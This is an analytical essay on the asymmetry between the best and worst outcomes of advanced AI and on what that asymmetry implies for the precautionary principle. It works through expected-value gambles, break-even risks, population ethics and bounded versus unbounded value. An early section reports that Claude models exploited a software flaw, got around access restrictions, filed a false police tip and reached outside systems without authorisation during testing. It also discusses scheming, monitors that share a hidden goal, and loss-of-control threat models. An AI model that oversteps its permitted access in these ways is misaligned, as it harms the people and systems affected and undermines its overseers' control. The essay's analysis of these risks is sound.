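# Are the worst outcomes of advanced AI more extreme than the best, and what follows for the precautionary principle?

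## Extreme outcomes, expected value and precaution

Informed people predict both the best and the worst events in human history from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that outperform the best human experts at most intellectual work. Some expect it to end most disease within a generation, while others, and sometimes the same people, think it could end humanity. A government or company that takes both predictions seriously has to decide whether to build such systems, and how fast, without a trial run.

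If the worst outcome of advanced AI is further from ordinary life than the best one, more probable, or harder to undo, that looks like a reason for caution. This reasoning draws on decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and on an old dispute in ethics about whether people who do not yet exist should count.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the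 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

Williams asked whether the proof is a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. It does at least make one older forecast more plausible. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what could go right, Dario Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei is hardly a neutral forecaster, but the part about theorems has already come true.

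Other news from the same year bears on the bad extreme. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For instance, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts one case in which the company had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them, and found that the tip had been marked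 as spam.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were less serious than incidents it had disclosed earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers one of those disclosures. It reports that some of the company's strongest models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests before release, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

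None of this comes close to a catastrophe, and a theorem is a long way from a cure for cancer. Mathematics needs no laboratory or clinical trials, so success there is weak evidence of how fast medicine will advance. A model that pushes past an obstacle to finish its assigned task is also different from a model with plans of its own. That distinction is important in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay whose author writes in a personal capacity and not for OpenAI or Harvard. The author calls the present pattern "bounded misalignment": models cut corners on a task, or pursue it too eagerly, but they do not pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal. If that is right, one model can still reliably check another, whereas adding more models as monitors would be useless if they shared a hidden goal. The author grants that scheming could emerge as systems improve,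 and that testing for it will get harder.

### The extremes people have in mind

Amodei's essay gives the fullest picture of the good extreme. He predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he thinks many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that CRISPR is based on, but they took about another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. With many more skilled researchers, human or artificial, the rate of such discoveries might rise tenfold. Amodei doubts that it would rise a hundredfold over a single year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have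 to wait for the results of others.

Amodei derives a list of outcomes from this: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. At that point, medicine might advance fast enough for people then alive to live as long as they wanted, though Amodei doesn't guarantee that this is biologically possible. Amodei also admits that the list isn't based on a rigorous method. The best outcomes include abundance as well as better health. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* describes a future in which faster growth pays for a shorter working week, a universal basic income and health insurance.

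The bad extreme is really several different outcomes, and they are not equally bad.

Extinction is the clearest example of an extreme bad outcome. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, calls extinction the expected result if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. The paper argues that progress will not stop at the human level and that systems that capable will very probably pursue goals. It says these goals will very probably be the wrong ones, because developers lack the means to instil the right ones, and that a system far stronger than humanity with the wrong goals would be lethal. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* disputes the claims about goals, based on how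 current models fail.

Humanity could permanently lose control to AI systems without anyone being killed. Those systems would then determine its future, and people would have no way to take that decision back. One way this could happen is through AI research, where each generation of models helps build the next and flaws could grow from one generation to another without anyone being able to trace them.

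AI could help a tyranny last even if the AI never rebels. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe how a regime could use AI for censorship and mass surveillance and so concentrate power irreversibly. Past dictatorships depended on officials and soldiers, who could leak information or refuse orders. AI systems doing the same work might never do either, so a tyranny that used them could outlast any earlier one.

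Another possible outcome is mass suffering, a future in which vast numbers of people, animals or digital minds have lives so bad that it would be better for them never to have lived. Philosophers call this possibility an s-risk, short for suffering risk. It is the most speculative outcome discussed here, but it matters most when comparing how extreme the best and worst outcomes are, because it is clearly worse than a future in which no one exists.

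Hendrycks and colleagues use "existential" for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including permanent dystopia as well as extinction. That category is sensible for policy, but it groups together outcomes of very different value. If extinction has a value of zero, then a drab, unfree world in which most people still find life worth living has a positive value, while a world of mass suffering has a negative one, possibly far below zero.

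The same people often believe in both extremes. In January 2026 Amodei published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time about the dangers. It warns that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether we have the maturity to use it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

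### One gamble, worked through

Suppose a society can either carry on as it is or build a powerful new technology. Give extinction the value 0 and carrying on the value 100. If the society builds it, four things might happen.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass suffering | 1% | −1,000 | −10 |
| Extinction | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Incomes rise by 60% | 80% | 120 | 96 |
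| Incomes rise tenfold | 10% | 200 | 20 |

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Its tails are its far ends, here the top two rows and the bottom one. The expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, which here is 106. Carrying on is certain to be worth 100, so someone who goes by expected value should build, though the margin is small.

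Now suppose that mass suffering is twice as bad, at −2,000. The total drops to 96, and the society should not build. Leaving the value at −1,000 but raising its probability from 1% to 2%, while lowering the probability of extinction by the same amount, has the same effect. The decision therefore depends on the value and probability of an outcome that will almost certainly not happen, and nobody can estimate either number to within a factor of two. Even the probability of extinction is very uncertain. MIRI quotes two statements by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. In one, he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In another, from April 2024, he put the existential threat at more than 50%.

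The values in the table are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is and not how much of something it contains. An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so in the table each doubling of income adds the same amount, 30 points. A tenfold rise is a little over three doublings, so it adds about 100. If value instead rose in direct proportion to income, the two good outcomes would be worth 160 and 1,000, and the expected value would be 218. Making mass suffering twice as bad would then hardly matter. Much of the disagreement about how large a risk is acceptable comes from different assumptions about how value rises with income, which have nothing to do with AI.

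A casino can rely on averages because it takes many bets, but it is less clear why an average should guide a choice that humanity makes only once. The standard reply is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility, and the proof does not assume that gambles are repeated. One of the conditions, continuity, is a stronger assumption than it sounds. It requires that for any terrible outcome there is some probability so small that a person would accept it in exchange for a gain. Someone who holds that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction, however small, rejects continuity. Most people seem to accept it for their own lives, since they take small risks of death for modest gains, for example when they cross a road.

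### Whose lives count

The table also does not specify whose good its values measure. The existing-people view (philosophers call it a person-affecting view) counts only benefits and harms to people alive now. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might come to exist.

The existing-people view and the impersonal view can lead to opposite conclusions about the same gamble. Most people alive today will die within several decades anyway. On the existing-people view, extinction therefore takes from each person the rest of a normal life, while success might add a century to it, and each year of delay means more people die before the cures arrive. On the impersonal view, extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, which could be an enormous number of people. A delay of a few decades matters little by comparison, because those generations would still get the cures.

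The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the first position in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that building superintelligence is unlike Russian roulette and more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Unlike someone who declines to play roulette, a patient who declines surgery still has a fatal disease. Bostrom finds that, for existing people, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

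In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that his analysis leaves the impersonal perspective for another time and that an overall verdict would need to consider other factors too. One reader objected that people would nevertheless cite the calculation as a general case for speed. The reply, in the comments under the paper, was that the existing-people view is worth studying separately because it may be one component of a more plausible ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65, an objection that someone who accepts the existing-people view could also make.

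The choice of view matters in practice because the people making the decision are all alive now. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum essay on when to release artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human mind can), treats the release as a gamble. It finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A safety technique that lowers the danger might then lead such actors to release the AI sooner, which would undo some of the gain in safety.

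### Why asymmetry seems to support precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a possible serious harm before there is proof that it will occur.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ a great deal, but an asymmetry between the extremes is a natural argument for all of them. If the society facing the gamble refuses a technology that would have been safe, it loses an improvement but can perhaps try again later, whereas if it builds a lethal one, it cannot. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, it seems reasonable to lean towards avoiding the worse one, much as people insure a house they do not expect to burn down. The expected value of the gamble also depended on a probability of 1% that might as well have been 2%, and a rule that does not wait for that number would spare the society from having to pretend to know it.

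Bostrom's surgery comparison directly challenges the argument for refusing, which assumes that refusal is safe. For a patient who is already ill, it is not. It is also not always obvious which action is the cautious one. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* points out that restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties would make misuse by terrorists harder, but would also give those parties an advantage that could lead to a lasting tyranny. People who fear terrorist misuse and people who fear tyranny could therefore both appeal to precaution while asking for opposite laws.

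## Three ways in which outcomes can be asymmetric

The case for caution can rest on the size of the worst outcome, its likelihood or its permanence. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, but they are easy to confuse when the danger is extinction.

Outcomes are asymmetric in size when the worst feasible outcome is further below zero value than the best is above it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in constant torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. With enough victims, the loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, even though the catastrophe is temporary. Greaves treats the scenario as unrealistic.

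Outcomes are asymmetric in likelihood when one extreme is more probable than the other. Suppose a hospital tries scheduling software that has a 70% chance of making the average wait an hour longer and a 30% chance of making it an hour shorter. The bad result is more likely, but it is no bigger than the good one, and the hospital can go back to its old software either way.

Outcomes are asymmetric in permanence when a catastrophe would end all later chances of benefit, but a benefit would not rule out a later catastrophe. For example, a library might be as likely to lose a unique manuscript in a fire as to acquire another, equally valuable one. The library could never recover the burnt manuscript, whereas it could still lose the new one in a fire the next year.

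The asymmetries can also run in opposite directions. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, started up in 2000, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. New physics was a likely but modest benefit, whereas the catastrophe would have been enormous but was extremely improbable. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a risk as high as one published upper bound would have been unacceptable even after counting the benefits of the experiment. The paper also grants that the experiment might have contributed to an unforeseen discovery with very large benefits for future people, and that the chance of this was not necessarily small compared with one in a million billion. Comparing the worst case with the typical benefit leaves out that possibility.

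### Where to put zero

Whether a bad outcome is further below zero than a good one is above it depends on where zero is. If we divide the scale of the earlier gamble by 100, extinction is still 0, carrying on as now is 1 and the 60% rise in incomes is 1.2. Compared with carrying on as now, extinction is then a loss of 1, and the best future might be a gain of 0.2 or of 49. The loss from extinction therefore isn't necessarily larger than the gain from abundance, because extinction can only take away what there is to lose, while the possible gain has no obvious limit.

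The worst outcomes could still be more extreme than the best for any of three reasons. Benefits may level off, so that even great abundance is worth little more than the present. Some futures may be worse than extinction. And if humanity would probably have reached a great future anyway, extinction would mean losing that future as well as the present world.

The zero point is a convention. Decision theorists measure how much someone values an outcome by the gambles that person would accept for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way up your scale. You could give Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff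 1, or you could give them 1, 4 and 5, and both sets of numbers would describe the same preferences. Buchak, in a handbook chapter also titled *Decision Theory*, therefore denies that the zero point is a "real" fact about what a person values.

Whether the worst future is more extreme than the best can depend on the zero point from which both are measured. Suppose the worst future is worth −10, extinction 0, the present world 1, and the best future 11. The best future is further from extinction than the worst is, by 11 to 10, but the worst is further from the present world, also by 11 to 10.

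Another possible baseline is what people currently expect. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event that leaves much more expected value than before. The origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe. Suppose that humanity has a 95% chance of a future worth 50 and a 5% chance of extinction, worth 0, for an expected value of 47.5. Reaching the good future would add only 2.5 to that, while extinction would subtract 47.5. If the probabilities were reversed, success would add 47.5 and extinction would subtract 2.5. With this baseline, an optimist about AI will therefore see extinction as the larger change and a pessimist will see success as the larger one, even if they agree on how good each outcome would be.

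One can also measure outcomes against the best future humanity could reach. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that an older definition of Bostrom's does this by counting the destruction of humanity's potential as a catastrophe, which makes failing to achieve something wonderful a catastrophe too. On this scale no outcome counts as a gain, and outcomes differ only in how much is lost.

### The break-even risk

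A choice between gambles depends on the distances between outcomes, and those stay in the same proportion wherever the zero is. Suppose that building advanced AI leads either to extinction, with probability *p*, or to the best future, with value *B*. The expected value of building is *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *B*, and the value of refusing is 1. The two are equal when (1 − *p*) × *B* = 1, which gives the break-even risk:

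*p* = 1 − (value of present)/(value of best) = 1 − 1/*B*

If the best future is worth 1.2, the break-even risk is 17%, and if it is worth 50, the break-even risk is 98%. Bostrom uses the same formula in his simplest model, measuring value in years of life. He compares 40 remaining years without superintelligence to about 1,400 with it, which gives a break-even risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

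It would be strange to conclude from this that humanity should accept a 98% risk of extinction, because the number 50 may itself be defined by willingness to take that risk. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, defines quantities of value through gambles, much as in the holiday example. It counts a near-best future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. On such a scale, calling the best future 50 times as good as the present means that one would accept an extinction risk of up to 98% to get it. Someone who rejects that risk therefore values the best future at less than 50 times the present. The formula adds information only when the values come from another source, such as an estimate of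 how much extra income or extra years of life are worth.

Some serious views imply a very high break-even risk. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives humanity a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but estimates that the future we should expect if it does is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. These figures are close to its author's own views. If refusing the gamble led to that expected future, the break-even risk would be above 90%. It can be higher still on views that make value proportional to the resources a civilisation uses well. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, and notes that on such views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of this utopia. Forethought concedes that this can seem fanatical, and mentions it as one motive for treating value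 as bounded, meaning that it has a ceiling.

The formula also allows only two outcomes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* defines "Dichotomy" as the claim that the future is almost certain to be worth either close to nothing or some specific very high amount. If that is false, *B* has to be an average over everything success might bring. Suppose success means a 90% chance of a future worth 1.2 and a 10% chance of one worth 50. The average is 6.08 and the break-even risk is 84%. Nearly all of that 84% is due to an outcome that probably won't happen even if the technology is safe.

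Failure can vary too. If failure has value *F*, which may be below zero, and refusing has value *S*, the break-even risk becomes:

*p* = (*B* − *S*)/(*B* − *F*)

Adding the same amount to all three values doesn't change the break-even risk, so it doesn't matter where zero is set. With the present at 1, success at 1.2 and failure at −10, the break-even risk is 0.2/11.2, or about 1.8%, compared with 17% when failure meant extinction.

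| Average value of failure | Best future worth 1.2 | Best future worth 2 | Best future worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 17% | 50% | 98% |
| −1 | 9% | 33% | 96% |
| −10 | 1.8% | 8% | 82% |
| −1,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% |

Futures worse than extinction can matter even if only a few failures lead to them. The row for −1 describes a technology whose failures end in extinction nine times out of ten and in a future worth −10 the tenth time. If the best future is only a little better than the present, that one case in ten nearly halves the acceptable risk. It makes almost no difference if the best future is worth 50. Failure then has to be hundreds of times as bad as the present is good before caution is the better choice at ordinary estimates of the risk.

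### The argument from permanence

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the claim that AI's benefits justify its risks by pointing out that "extinction is forever". They therefore want developers to go slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. They reject the comparison with a new drug's side effects because the risks of AI are global. Some people want to hurry towards settling space and suggest that each year of delay loses humanity a galaxy. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that extinction could lose humanity the whole cosmos.

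Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Extinction ends every later chance of benefit.
2. Success does not rule out a later catastrophe.
3. If humanity waits, it can still have most of the benefits later.
4. Waiting makes the technology safer.
5. Therefore humanity should wait until the risk is negligible.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't state the premise about success, but without it the good outcome could be as final as the bad one.

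Whether human extinction ends every chance of benefit depends on what comes afterwards. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if intelligent and sentient successors take our place. Someone who thinks that AI systems could have good lives might therefore deny that a world without humans has lost everything. Catastrophes that humanity survives can also be more or less permanent. Greaves describes a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever falling, and sees no reason to deny that it is an existential catastrophe just because escape is possible.

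The conclusion depends more on the premise that the benefits will still be available later. Suppose that if humanity refuses the gamble today, it has a probability *q* of reaching the best future safely later, and otherwise carries on at a value of 1. Refusing is then worth *qB* + (1 − *q*), and the break-even risk falls from 1 − 1/*B* to (1 − *q*)(1 − 1/*B*). For a best future worth 50, it drops from 98% to 49% if *q* is one half, and to about 1% if *q* is 99%. It falls because the loss from a catastrophe now includes the chance of reaching the best future later. For the break-even risk to be as low as the 0.001% target, the chance of missing the best future by waiting would have to be only about one in 100,000.

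On the cosmic scale that Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from their opponents, waiting does seem to lose very little, provided that waiting is itself safe. *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that humanity could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to galaxies and each year of delay loses one of them, a 0.001% risk of extinction is as bad as 200,000 years of delay. But suppose that war, engineered pandemics and other dangers gave humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year (a made-up figure). A year's delay would then lose the equivalent of 20 million galaxies, and it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

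On the existing-people view, waiting also causes permanent losses. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and none of them can benefit from a cure found later. On this view, the permanence of losses is a reason for haste as well as caution.

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt the remaining premise, that success does not rule out a later catastrophe. A superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons, and warn of the likely consequences of major decisions. Suppose again that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, so that humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. If a safe superintelligence cut the risk to 0.001%, humanity could expect to last about 100,000 years, and this good outcome would be almost as lasting as a bad one. If every year is equally good, success would then be worth 100 times as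 much as refusal, even if nobody's daily life improved, and the break-even risk would be 99%.

But the superintelligence would have to make the whole world safer, and the right goals may not be enough for that. Loss of control over AI is only one of the four sources of catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, along with malicious use, competitive races and accidents within organisations. A system that faithfully serves one owner could make malicious use and competitive races worse. To make a good future hard to reverse, somebody would also need the power to stop others from reversing it, and Forethought warns that the first generation with that power might lock in values it had not thought through.

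The premise is much more likely to hold for the benefits that Amodei predicts. A cure for most cancers would save many lives, but it would not stop a rival laboratory from building a lethal system ten years later.

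## Whether the worst futures are worse than the best are good

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good. If that is true, an equal chance of either is worse than extinction, and a small chance of the worst can outweigh a much larger chance of the best.

MacAskill still ends the chapter optimistic, because he thinks the best futures are more likely than the worst. But if pain counts for more than pleasure, the future must contain "considerably more goods than bads" for its expected value to be positive.

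### How much bliss would make up for a day of torture

One way to test the claim is to ask how many days of perfect bliss would make up for one day of the worst torture. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that for most of us, no emotional high would be worth torture of the same length.

Suppose it takes *N* days of bliss to make up for one day of torture. If the best future contains as many days of bliss as the worst contains of torture, and extinction is worth 0, then we can value the best future at 1 and the worst at −*N*. A gamble between the two is better than extinction only if the chance of the best future is above *N*/(*N* + 1). This threshold is 50% if *N* is 1, 91% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 100.

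Survey estimates of how many happy people it takes to outweigh one unhappy person differ widely. Magnus Vinding, who argues that preventing suffering should take priority, discusses a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues in his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* On average, participants thought a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one to be better than no population at all. But a pilot study asked how many happy people a new world would need for participants to push a button to create it, if it also contained 10 people who generally suffer. The median ratio was 100 happy people for every one who suffers.

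One of the researchers, commenting under Vinding's critique, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single study of this kind. The same comment reports a result that casts further doubt on the answers. When participants compared the best bliss imaginable with the worst suffering imaginable, they wanted at least 72% of people to be blissful, or about 2.6 for each sufferer. When the happiness was extremely mild but the suffering was unchanged, they wanted 82% to be happy, or about 4.6 for each sufferer. I doubt that anyone who had really pictured 18 people in lifelong agony would think 82 faintly pleasant lives made up for it. I suspect many participants simply chose a comfortable majority.

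Philosophers also disagree about how much pain counts relative to equally intense pleasure. According to Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014), the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick held that a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. Others hold that pleasure is not good at all. Hurka objects that a life with many intense pleasures and a few mild pains would then not be worth living, and finds it more plausible that pain counts for some finite amount more than equally intense pleasure. One can also give extra weight to the most intense pains, so that relieving one person's agony matters more than relieving two people's pains of just over half the intensity. The worst futures would presumably consist of the most intense pain, so this would make them even worse.

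On the other hand, the best experiences may be better than most people suppose. Forethought quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Forethought doubts that either man would have made the trade. But both had human brains, and a mind designed for bliss might be capable of far greater bliss than theirs.

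### Ceilings and floors on value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes another way to arrive at the asymmetry. Even if a unit of pain doesn't outweigh a unit of pleasure, the asymmetry follows if the value of good things levels off as they accumulate and the disvalue of bad things does not.

They give extinction the value 0, if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity, and the best feasible future the value 1. (Earlier examples in this report gave the present the value 1.) "Best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go.

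On an unbounded view, value has no upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on the linear version, where the billionth galaxy of flourishing adds as much value as the first. If such a view also counts pleasure and pain equally, the worst future is about as bad as the best one is good, at −1 on a scale where the best is 1.

On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia can be better than a tiny chance of something far larger.

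If the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe will have almost no effect on human choices. Everything humanity could do is then a tiny step along a very long curve, and a curve is almost straight over a tiny step, so the view will behave like a linear one. To affect human choices, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, which has an odd drawback. Someone who caps that difference can prefer option A to option B even though, for every level of total value, B gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching it, and for some levels a better one.

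Anyone who accepts a ceiling also has to decide how to combine goods and bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. Separate aggregation adds up the goods and applies the ceiling to that total, does the same for the bads with a floor (if there is one), and then adds the two results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first and then applies the curve to the difference.

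A made-up function shows the difference. Let one unit of goods be a common-sense utopia around one star, and let one unit of bads be an equal amount of suffering. Let *g* units of goods be worth *g*/(*g* + 1). One unit is then worth 0.5, nine units are worth 0.9, and no amount is worth more than 1. Bads work the same way in reverse, with a floor at −1. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare 10 units of goods and one of bads with 5 units of goods and no bads:

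| Outcome | Added up separately | Added up jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Someone who aggregates separately prefers the smaller, purer future, whereas someone who aggregates jointly prefers the larger, mixed one.

Joint aggregation has a strange consequence, which the essay calls scale tipping. If enough galaxies of flourishing exactly cancel a million galaxies of horrors, the total is 0, as if nobody existed. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star then raises the value to 0.5 under the function above, halfway to the best possible, although nothing has changed for anyone in those galaxies.

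### Why a floor seems implausible

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any meaningful limit on how bad a future can be, however goods and bads are combined. Suppose that a future contains 1,000 star systems of torture and nothing good. On the function above, its value is about −0.999. Since the floor is −1, more torture can lower the value by no more than 0.001. If we aggregate goods and bads separately, adding a hundredth of a common-sense utopia raises the value by almost 0.01. It would therefore be right to create a trillion more star systems of torture to gain that small utopia, which seems monstrous.

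With joint aggregation, the problem arises with gambles. Starting from the same 1,000 star systems of torture, someone could take a 50–50 gamble between vastly more torture and just enough goods to cancel the existing torture. The gamble is worth about −0.5, which is better than the starting value of −0.999, so on this view one should take it.

The essay adds that any dystopia could be made twice as bad by making it much bigger or the suffering worse. The argument from ceilings depends on whether something similar is true of utopias, and it seems to be. If doubling the size of a paradise also doubles its value, there is no ceiling, and we are back to the linear view, on which the best and worst futures mirror each other. This argument for asymmetry therefore needs value to have a ceiling but no floor. Many people do have both intuitions. The difference between a trillion happy lives and two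 trillion matters little to them, but the difference between a trillion tortured lives and two trillion does matter. These reactions may not survive reflection, since people are bad at picturing large numbers.

The opposite asymmetry, with a high ceiling and a shallow floor, looks worse. Forethought asks us to imagine adding more and more of a mixture of many bads and a tiny amount of goods. The world would get worse at first, but once the bads reached their floor, it would start to improve, and with enough of the mixture it would become good overall.

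### One bad part in 10²²

Separate aggregation makes a good future fragile. Suppose a civilisation fills all of the about 10²² stars humanity could affect and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads, and that goods and bads count equally.

1. A common-sense utopia around one star is at least halfway to the ceiling, since the ceiling was meant to reflect the intuition that such a world is already very good.
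2. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bads is at least halfway to the floor.
3. One part in 10²² of the civilisation's resources is one star system's worth.
4. The goods are worth nearly 1 and the bads are worth −0.5 or less, so the whole future is worth less than 0.5.

The future misses half of what was achievable because of a flaw that nobody could find by looking. The same share of today's global wealth of $400 trillion would be about four millionths of a cent.

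Without a floor, if each bad star system counts for a full −1, one cancels out the rest of the civilisation and a second makes the whole worse than extinction. People adopt a ceiling to keep tiny chances of paradise from dominating their decisions, but they can end up letting tiny amounts of suffering dominate instead. This is a good reason to doubt the ceiling, or at least one so low that a single solar system can get halfway there, though one might also take it as a discovery about how much suffering matters.

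### Two options on three views

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the stakes with these values for four futures on three utilitarian views:

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 stands for any tiny positive number. The −10,000 is also illustrative, since without a floor, only the available resources limit how bad the worst future can be. MacAskill's claim that the worst is much worse than the best is good therefore holds only in the last column.

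Small differences between the views change how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a society can choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a technology that leads to either the best future or the worst. The gamble breaks even when the risk of the worst future is about 50% on the unbounded view, 10% on the view with both a ceiling and a floor, and 0.002% on the view with only a ceiling.

The essay then describes two more realistic options. A safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat dystopia as the worst feasible future, we can multiply each outcome's probability by its value and add up the results for each option. This calculation is an illustration added here, not one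 from Moorhouse and MacAskill.

| Option | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

On the unbounded view, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing, so the safety-focused option lowers the chance of getting nearly all possible value from 70% to 5%. On both bounded views, the safety-focused option is better.

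The safety-focused option would win on those views even if dystopia were no worse than extinction, because the upside-focused option would be worth 0.7, less than 0.77. The preference for safety comes from the ceiling, since a modest utopia already has 80% of the maximum value. The missing floor determines how strong that preference is. On the view with a ceiling but no floor, a one in 14,000 chance of dystopia, approximately, would be enough to make the upside-focused option worse than extinction.

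That strength counts against the view as well as against the gamble. Suppose the safety-focused option had a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst future, and its chance of extinction were lower by the same amount. Its value would fall from 0.77 to −0.23, so on this view extinction would be better than an option that leads to utopia 95% of the time. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that views of this kind may favour human extinction, and they count this against such views. They add that even then extinction might not be better, if aliens would settle our part of the universe and were more likely than us to do something terrible with it.

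### Putting the views on one scale

Someone unsure which view is right might give each a probability of one third and take the average. With the numbers above, this strongly favors the safety-focused option, which averages 0.53, over the upside-focused option, which averages −333.

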